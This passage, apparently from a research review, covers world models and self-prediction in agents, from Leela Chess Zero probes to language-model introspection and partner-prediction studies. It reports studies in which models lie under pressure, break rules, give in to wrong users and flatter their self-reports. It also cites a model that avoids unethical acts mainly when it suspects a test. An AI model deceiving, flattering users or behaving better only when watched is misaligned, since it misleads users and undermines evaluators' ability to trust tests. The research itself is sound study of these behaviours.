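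The agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate of δ if its chance of success on every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other. They show how to work out P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, from the agent's choices alone.

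Suppose a robot knows its way around a building with a sticky door, which opens on 70% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to push the door ten times and gives it two possible targets. Either the door must open at most r times, or it must open more than r times. The robot commits to the first target by pressing a green button and to the second by pressing a red one. The observer repeats this with different values of r:

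- If r is 6, the door will open more than six times with a probability of 65%, so the robot presses red.
- If r is 7, the door will open at most seven times with a probability of 62%, so the robot presses green.

The robot switches at 7, so the observer can infer that the door opens on between 64% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes instead of ten, a good robot would switch at 70, and the range would narrow to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

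A less competent robot gives less precise information. With a failure rate of 40%, it might press red when r is 7. Its chance of success would then be 38%, which is still more than 60% of the best possible chance. In general, the error in the observer's estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For the sticky door, this guarantees the following maximum errors:

| Failure rate | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
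|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if its failure rate holds for long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, the guarantee at depth 101 with a failure rate of 10% would limit the error only to 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might not encode that the door ever opens.

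Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. A robot that has to open a door in one step only needs to know which action is most likely to open it. It will push whether pushing works 51% of the time or 99%, as long as nothing else works better. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses correctly.

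They conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. This goes against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal ones. But as they point out, their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A gigantic table that listed a good action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. Writing the table would take a great deal of knowledge about the world, but an agent could use it without planning, by looking up each action instead of comparing possible futures.

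### Whether the theorem extends to other agents

The theorem by Richens and colleagues has some implications for other agents, although they prove nothing about them. Suppose Ruth and Ben play their game repeatedly, and Ben passes 80% of the time regardless of what has happened before. To Ruth, Ben is then like the sticky door. If she can achieve sufficiently long goals that depend on how often he passes, an observer could recover the 80% from her choices, so her policy must encode an accurate other-model.

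That other-model can be just a number, which Ruth's tally of past rounds would provide. So the theorem doesn't support the strong claim, which requires her to represent what Ben believes and wants.

Most opponents of interest also break the theorem's assumptions. If Ben learns from experience, the rules of Ruth's environment change as she plays. His memories could count as part of the state, but then Ruth can't return to an earlier state if he never forgets anything. If he passes only when he trusts her, the result of her move depends on something she can't see. If he can tell what she is aiming for, the result may also depend on her goal, even when the state and her action are the same. This theorem doesn't cover such cases, though related theorems may well do so.

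This matters for Richens and colleagues' suggestion about evolution. They point out that world models can support social understanding, and that animals might acquire such models by finding their way around alone. They think this could "explain away" theories like Robin Dunbar's, on which social complexity drove the growth of intelligence. But an animal could have a perfect model of a forest and still know nothing about its rivals. At most, the theorem suggests that some of the machinery for predicting others could have had a non-social origin.

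### Whether it extends to the agent's own behaviour

The gap is wider for self-models. The probability P(s′ | s, a) describes what happens if the robot pushes the door, but not how likely the robot is to push it. An agent could therefore have a perfect world model without having a prediction of its own later actions.

It does follow that the agent has what it needs for a self-model, namely a world model and a policy. Anyone with both can simulate the agent by looking up its action, working out the result, looking up the next action, and so on. In principle the agent could do the same, but the theorem leaves open whether it ever does.

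The theorem also measures every agent against a perfect one, which makes self-knowledge hard to see. The chess player from earlier would win 60% of the time with the safe move but only 51% with the rook sacrifice, while a perfect player would win every game by sacrificing. Compared with the perfect player, someone who knows their own limits and plays safe has a failure rate of 40%, and an overconfident player who sacrifices has one of 49%. Better self-knowledge appears only as a slightly lower failure rate, which could just as easily have come from better chess.

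### Looking inside a chess network

Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether it represents its own later moves. Erik Jenner and colleagues did this for Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally searches a tree of possible moves, but they switched the search off and kept only the policy network. Even without search, a network like this plays far better than most amateurs.

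Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learned to predict which move a search would choose. It could have done this by recognising patterns, without working out any later moves. But researchers can look for later moves inside it more easily because it keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and these sets hold information about moves to those squares.

Jenner and colleagues count each player's moves separately. The first move is the one the network has to choose now, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's own next move. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it, the pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. When they report that the network represents the best move "two turns ahead", they mean a move by the network's own side, like this rook move.

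They started with about 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and kept only those that Leela solved and a much weaker network found difficult. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that there was one clear line to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent replies by moving to the square that the first piece has just moved to, usually to capture it. The results were weaker for the other 17%.

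They then looked for the third move in three ways.

First, they changed each position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the original solution no longer worked but the weaker network's output hardly changed. They ran Leela on both versions and copied its activity on a single square from the changed version into the original. Copying the square where the third move would land reduced Leela's confidence in the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's landing square and the square they had altered, the most influential square in each puzzle had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

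Next, they found a component that seems to carry information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. They set one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this reduced Leela's confidence in the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%.

Finally, they trained the probes mentioned earlier, which predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. Probes can sometimes solve a problem on their own, so the researchers also trained some on a copy of Leela with random numbers in place of everything it had learned. Those probes were right only 15% of the time.

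Together, these results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in at least some difficult positions. A probe alone would only show that information about the third move is present, but the interventions show that the network uses it. The results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, because positions in those games are usually easier than these puzzles.

It is less clear what kind of self-model this is. The network may assume that it will play the best move, or it may predict the move it will actually play. The puzzles can't distinguish between the two because the researchers kept only those where Leela would play the best move. A better test would use positions where Leela will make a mistake on its next turn, and check whether its activity represents the mistake or the correct move.

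### Further moves and other lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are also the network's own, and found traces of both. The strength of the traces depended on the type of position, and the seventh move seemed close to the limit of what the network can represent.

| Move | Whose move | Probes | Effect of changing activity on its landing square |
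|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd and 4th | Opponent's | Clear information about both | No clear effect |
| 3rd | Network's own | 92% accurate in the original study | Large |
| 5th | Network's own | Clear information | From almost none to large |
| 7th | Network's own | Slightly better than with a random network | Small |

The opponent's moves are an exception. Cruz could read them from the network's activity, but changing that activity on their landing squares made no clear difference to the network's choice. The network may still take the opponent into account. Jenner and colleagues suggest that their puzzles made the reply too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't lower its rating of its own first move. Without the information that a pawn could take its knight, for example, the network might rate moving the knight there even higher. The information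 may also be spread over many squares, so changing one at a time would miss it. For now, the evidence that Leela uses a model of its own later moves is much stronger than the evidence that it uses one of its opponent's.

Cruz also asked whether the network considers more than one line of play. He needed positions where it rated two first moves about equally but clearly favored one continuation for each, and only 609 out of more than four million puzzles met his conditions. In these, disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it was comparing the two lines. But there were few examples of each type of position, and Cruz says he can't tell whether the network is planning or has learned very sophisticated patterns.

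### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

A network that makes a bad move may still have worked out the right one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found positions where this seems to happen in Leela. A position passes through the network's 15 layers in turn, and the researchers determined which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They call a position a "forgotten puzzle" if the network would have chosen the correct move after an earlier layer but chose a different one after the last. Under nearly the same conditions as the original study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

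They repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the solved puzzles, and the network's remaining confidence in the correct first move still depended on information about the third. So the network had looked ahead, but its last layers selected a different move.

About 87% of these puzzles involve sacrificing material, and the network usually preferred a move that neither captured nor gave check. Its late layers seem to favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

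That supports their explanation, but not conclusively, because the adjusted network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Since the solutions to these puzzles are often sacrifices, a more aggressive network might do better whether or not it had already found the answer. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved.

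The training goal doesn't seem to be the cause. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of the search effort went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it.

The researchers kept only puzzles where Leela would play all the later moves correctly if someone made the first one for it. So, like the card-playing agent that avoids starting with a diamond, Leela rejects a plan that it would carry out perfectly. The cause is probably different, since the card player learned from players who often failed to finish, while Leela seems to have a general preference for safety.

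These puzzles also make it harder to draw conclusions from performance. Someone who saw only Leela's final moves might conclude that it couldn't see two moves ahead, even though it had the information. And an agent can have an accurate model of its later moves without benefiting from it, if something else determines what it does.

### Predicting an agent from its plans

Sokoban is a simpler place to look for self-models because it has no opponent. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Good players therefore have to plan their own moves well in advance.

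Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared four agents that play Sokoban. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, searches using a learned world model. Thinker also has a world model but learns how to use it. DRC has no separate world model or search procedure, but it plays better when given more time to compute, which suggests that it has learned to plan internally. IMPALA shows no sign of planning. The researchers trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions from the position and the action the agent had just chosen, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right.

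For MuZero, the predictor was right 40% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 87% when it could also see the line of play that MuZero had explored most in its search. Thinker's plans helped about as much. MuZero's plan is therefore a fairly accurate self-model that anyone can read. It isn't perfect, partly because MuZero searches again on every turn and may choose a different plan.

Access to the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA improved their predictors only moderately. Because IMPALA's predictor improved even though IMPALA isn't supposed to have hidden plans, the improvement for DRC doesn't establish that DRC has them. The activity may instead describe the position in a way that makes it easier to learn from. Chung and colleagues say that telling these explanations apart would mean working out what the activity represents. Researchers have since begun to do this. According to Sandmann and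 colleagues, studies by Thomas Bush and colleagues in 2025 and Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues in 2026 identified planning inside networks that play Sokoban and showed that it affects the networks' actions.

Chung and colleagues also predicted the actions of DRC and IMPALA by running each agent's policy in a learned world model. With an accurate world model, this worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. An agent can therefore be very predictable to someone who has its policy and a good world model, even if it has no plan for them to read.

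However, predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than predictions from plans when the researchers made the world models worse, for example by using a smaller network or by making the agents' actions fail at random a quarter of the time. A faulty world model can put the simulated agent in an impossible position, where it may behave in ways the real agent never would. A plan based on the same model may be poor, but it can still be a good guide to what the agent will do, because the agent uses it to decide.

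## How well language models predict themselves and their partners

Chung and colleagues had to train a separate network to predict what their Sokoban players would do. With a language model, researchers can ask the agent itself, then put it in the situation and check its answer. People now use language models as agents that plan and carry out tasks with many steps, so researchers can test the accuracy claim directly. If the claim is correct, an agent that misjudges its own later steps, or its partner's, will often make worse plans. Most experiments so far have measured only the accuracy of the predictions, and few have checked whether better predictions lead to better plans.

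### Models that study their own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models had to predict properties of their responses, such as the third letter, without writing the responses first. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Another model might improve just as much by studying the same records, so the researchers also trained models on each other's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although both had learned from the same examples. Binder and colleagues concluded that Llama had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. But their method failed when responses were long or when a model had to coordinate with copies of itself, and a planner often needs to predict long stretches of its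 own behaviour.

A reader of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers' blog post about the experiment, suggests a simpler explanation. The trained model may treat "What would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the answer?" and work out the answer without writing it out. This would still be a self-model in the planning sense. Ruth does the same when she predicts her last move by carrying out her own instruction to take the larger number.

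Another explanation is that models are good at predicting models similar to themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities that they and other models gave to pieces of text. The more similar two models were, the more closely one's answers matched the other's probabilities. Some of the similar models, for example, differed only in their random starting values. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this pattern would suggest. On this view, Llama beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama because GPT-4o is less similar to Llama, and a model nearly identical to Llama could have done about as well.

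Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how they would behave if a prompt were different. Both improved a lot, but each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their answers, and other models used the explanations to predict what the first models would do next. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of its behaviour by other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that only the model can see, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before they answer.

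It is therefore still unclear whether language models have privileged access. But a planner's predictions only need to be accurate, even if someone else could have made them too.

### Predicting the next words and the next decision

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested ten models without special training. In one task, a model had to name a particular word of its response, from the first to the tenth, before writing it. Scores ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across all the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). None of the other models was nearly identical to the model it was predicting, so this advantage could also arise because a model is more similar to itself than to the others.

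Another task comes closer to planning. The model faced an ethical dilemma with two options, and the researchers had it reason its way to a decision ten times. They then asked it, without letting it reason, which option it would end up choosing. For comparison, they also had it choose immediately, which they called its "gut" answer. They measured the gap between two sets of probabilities, p and q, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

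KL(p‖q) = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Suppose a model chooses to tell a friend the truth in 80% of the runs where it reasons. If its gut answer is 50% and its prediction is 70%, the gut answer has a divergence of 0.19 from the reasoned decisions and the prediction has a divergence of 0.03. GPT 5.2's predictions were likewise much closer to its reasoned decisions than its gut answers were.

This may not be a model of one's later self, though it looks like one. The researchers found that asking a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the text. They conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as reasoning would. If so, the model may just be considering the dilemma more carefully, and asking what a thoughtful person would decide might have the same effect.

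### Predicting habits

Planners also need to know how they tend to behave across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how well models know this, using nine tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking rules and giving in to a user who is wrong. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. In the test of giving in, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected, then asked the model to predict these rates.

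The table shows how well predictions matched a model's behaviour, averaged across the tests. A correlation of 1 means the predictions followed the rises and falls in its behaviour perfectly, and 0 means they did not track them.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
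| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The exact questions helped, with no clear difference between questions about the model itself and questions about AI agents in general. When the model was given a record of its own past behaviour, the correlation was 0.19, while a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. Larger models weren't clearly better at describing themselves. Some of the tests showed little variation specific to each model, because all the models did worse on the same subjects. In the tests of whether agents follow policies, however, nearly all the measurable variation was specific to each model.

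Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but very little knowledge of their own tendencies. Such a theory is still a self-model in the planning sense, much as it would be if a chess player predicted their own moves with Maia, which describes typical players at their level. It will be accurate only if the assistant is typical. The models' predictions also flattered them, because when a high rate of some behavior would be harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

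These results can be reconciled with those of Naphade and colleagues. Whatever determines a model's next few words may already be present in its internal activity when it reads the question. But Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single run of the network contains the rate at which the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. To predict that rate, the model would have to simulate many conversations or have already learned the rate.

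Researchers trained four models to predict their own rates of certain behaviours. The models learned to predict what they had trained on, but this didn't carry over well to other kinds of behaviour or question. The training also changed the behaviour itself, so the models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Suppose a model gives in 40% of the time, and learning this figure lowers the rate to 25%. The model will still report 40%. Training it on the new figure may change its behaviour again.

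### Self-prediction without introspection

Researchers often call successful self-prediction "introspection", but the two can come apart. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- The description is accurate.
- It depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
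- This influence is internal, and doesn't come from the model reading its own earlier output.
- The model represents the state *as* a state of its own before describing it.

A model that has learned from its records that it gives in 40% of the time can predict its own behavior without meeting the last three conditions. It might learn the same thing about another model in much the same way. Similarly, a model can correctly call itself a transformer because its training included that fact, without inspecting anything.

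Introspection can also occur without self-prediction. Lindsey recorded a pattern of activity linked to a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added it to a model's activity and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. These results meet the first three conditions, but Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the fourth. A model that can detect an injected concept may still be unable to predict what it will do ten steps later.

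One of his experiments is closer to planning because it involves intentions. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's response and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model said it was an accident. When he also added the internal activity that represents "bread" to the model's processing just before the word, the model tended to say the word was intentional. So the model seems to check what it had been about to say. A planner could use such a check to notice that it had departed from its plan, but the check only covers what it has already done and doesn't predict whether the plan will succeed.

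### Knowing when a plan will fail

An agent that knows its own limits can better decide which tasks to attempt. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the agent succeeds and costs it $1 if it fails. The agent should accept if its chance of success is above 50%. One that expects to succeed 80% of the time but succeeds only 40% of the time will accept and lose an average of 20 cents per contract. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models a series of such contracts and asked how confident they were before each decision. It concluded that models' poor knowledge of their own abilities limits how well they decide whether to take on tasks where failure is costly.

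Language models are also poor at predicting how long their work will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models' estimates for tasks with several steps were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. A model that underestimates by that much could leave only ten minutes before a deadline for an hour's work. The models also did no better than chance at telling which of two tasks would take longer when the pairs were chosen so that the more complicated-looking task wasn't necessarily slower.

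Training can improve such predictions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. The agent attempted each task several times and estimated its chance of success at every step. Training then rewarded estimates close to the eventual result, using a rule under which the agent scores best on average by reporting its true chance of success. If the penalty is the squared error, for instance, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time does best by saying 70%. The average gap between the trained agent's confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It also became better at choosing when to continue and when to stop or hand over to a person.

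This is the best evidence that better self-prediction can improve a language model's decisions, but the decision was whether to trust a plan, not which plan to choose. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, and mainly learned which tasks it would fail. Predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed was harder for it, and it would need that ability to choose between plans.

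None of these experiments shows that a language model made a better plan because it predicted its own later actions more accurately. To test this, researchers could tell a model its measured error rate at each step and see whether it chose different plans and did better with them.

### Predicting a partner's next action

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated human and a robot on 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates to the kitchen. The same language model controlled both, but they couldn't send each other messages about their plans. In some runs, each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

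If the partner is carrying a cup to a table, an agent that predicts "walk to the table" has recognised the current action. The next action is "put down the cup". The researchers first counted both answers as correct, then only the second. The stricter scoring cut the agents' accuracy by 36.5% on average, even when they had to name only the type of action. The best result among the four models fell from about 56% to 35%. Giving two of the models complete information about the house raised the best result only to 46%.

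Asking for predictions also made the agents less successful in 15 of 16 comparisons. The researchers suggest that agents acted on their predictions too soon. For example, a robot might leave the cups because it expects its partner to fetch them, and finish with the cups still on the table. In 11 of the comparisons, the agents did less unnecessary work when they made predictions, which fits this explanation.

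For one model, DeepSeek V3.2, the cost fell as its predictions improved:

| What the agents shared when in the same room | Robot's accuracy | Change in success rate from predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 28% | −7.1 points |
| Locations and states of objects | 37% | −6.6 points |
| A view of what the partner was doing | 44% | −5.2 points |
| Both | 49% | −2.4 points |

(Accuracy here means naming the type of the partner's current or next action.)

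This pattern would follow from the accuracy claim, but Gemini's results fit it only loosely and the two Llama models' results didn't fit it at all. Each figure comes from a single run, and the prediction instructions made the prompts longer, which may have caused some of the harm. Seeing what the partner was doing helped more. Without any instruction to predict, this information reduced unnecessary work for every model, from 38% to 28% of actions for DeepSeek.

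Szlatincsán and colleagues also suggest that the models may predict their partners by working out what they would do themselves, as in Self Other-Modeling. They call this self-projection and consider it plausible, but did not test it. When the agents shared only information about objects, the accuracy of Gemini's robot at predicting its partner rose from 38% to 49%, possibly because the partner now had the same information. If they are right, these partners were unusually easy to predict because they ran on the same model, and the method could do worse with a human partner.

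### When a better prediction does help

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) had more success in *ToM2Vec*. They trained a Qwen3-8B agent to predict its partner's reasoning as ten lists of numbers instead of in words. During training, the partner was a copy of the same model. They recorded the partner's internal activity at ten points in its reasoning, and the agent learned to produce similar activity from its own observations. They argue that such a prediction can keep several possibilities open, while a sentence tends to commit the agent to one.

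They then had it play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with the partner's reasoning hidden:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 |
| Told to think about its partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to write out its partner's reasoning | 97.6 |
| Trained to predict the reasoning as numbers | 106.7 |
| Given the partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 |

The last row gives the clearest support for the accuracy claim in any of these studies. The same model scored 23 points more with correct information about its partner than without it. The training closed about half of this gap, although it never rewarded the agent for playing well. It also made the agent better at answering questions about its partner's beliefs, desires and next actions, and helped it play with GPT-5.4, a much stronger partner it hadn't trained with. Better predictions therefore probably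 explain the higher scores, but the training may also have improved play in other ways.

In a negotiation game, the share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%. Sivakumaran and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but it is less convincing because there were only 100 negotiations for each agent.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that language-model agents coordinated worse when they reasoned about each other to different depths. An agent coordinated better when it estimated its partner's depth of reasoning from earlier rounds and used the estimate to predict the partner's action. Human players in the guessing game also do worse when they reason too many steps ahead of the others.

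### Partners as short programs

A planner may not need to work out what its partner is thinking if the partner is following a routine. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, had a language model watch an agent and write many short Python programs that could explain its behaviour. Their method, ROTE, then calculates how likely each program is:

P(program | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | program) × P(program)

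Suppose an agent on a grid has six possible actions, and ROTE starts with two equally likely programs for its behavior, "patrol clockwise" and "collect green blocks". ROTE assigns a 10% chance to the agent departing from its program, or 2% to each of the other five actions. If the agent makes a move that only the patrol program predicts, that program becomes 0.9/0.02 = 45 times as likely as the other. ROTE predicts the next action by running the most likely programs and weighting their outputs.

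The researchers compared ROTE with a network trained to imitate behaviour, a language model that predicted actions directly, and a method that inferred beliefs and goals. ROTE was more accurate than all three at predicting scripted agents and people on a grid. It predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did. It could also reuse a program when the agent moved to a new map, with some loss of accuracy. People were better than ROTE at predicting some behaviour with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

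This is further evidence against the strong claim, because the method that represented beliefs and goals predicted less accurately. But some of the scripted agents searched for particular objects, and a program that reproduces such a search contains something much like a goal. Jha and colleagues also suggest that if beliefs are just dispositions to act, inferring a program's internal states amounts to inferring beliefs.

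Programs would suit a planner because they take little compute to run once written. Looking ahead requires predictions for many possible futures, and the other methods that used language models had to generate new text for each prediction. However, Jha and colleagues tested only the predictions, so they didn't show that an agent with these programs would plan better.

### Whether training leads to self-models

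The LessWrong proposal that defines actions as self-fulfilling beliefs also argues that language models are under pressure to develop self-models:

1. Companies train assistants to satisfy people.
2. To do this well, a model has to predict what users want, including what they expect of the model.
3. A good model of those expectations includes a model of the assistant.
4. When the assistant works as an agent, its outputs change what happens next, so it also has to predict its own actions.

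The first step is a fact about how companies train these systems, and the second is plausible. The proposal's example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tends to avoid unethical actions when it thinks an artificial scenario is a trap, but not when it thinks the scenario is a puzzle. This suggests that the model considers what its testers expect, but doesn't show that it predicts its own behaviour.

The last two steps are conjecture. Most users expect roughly the same things of any assistant, so a model could meet their expectations with a general idea of how assistants behave, as Blandfort and Pawar found. They point out that neither learning from text nor training on human preferences rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. An agent that acts in the world would benefit from predicting itself, but it could also manage by checking the result of each action before choosing the next.

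*From Simulation to Enaction* provides some evidence against this argument. Only the assistant version of a Llama model was more confident when reading its own text, so assistant training can give a model some information specific to itself, at least about its next words. The ALFWorld agent also learned to predict its failures, but its training directly rewarded it for doing so. Researchers could test the argument properly by repeating Blandfort and Pawar's comparison at several stages of training to see whether models become better at predicting themselves than at predicting assistants in general.
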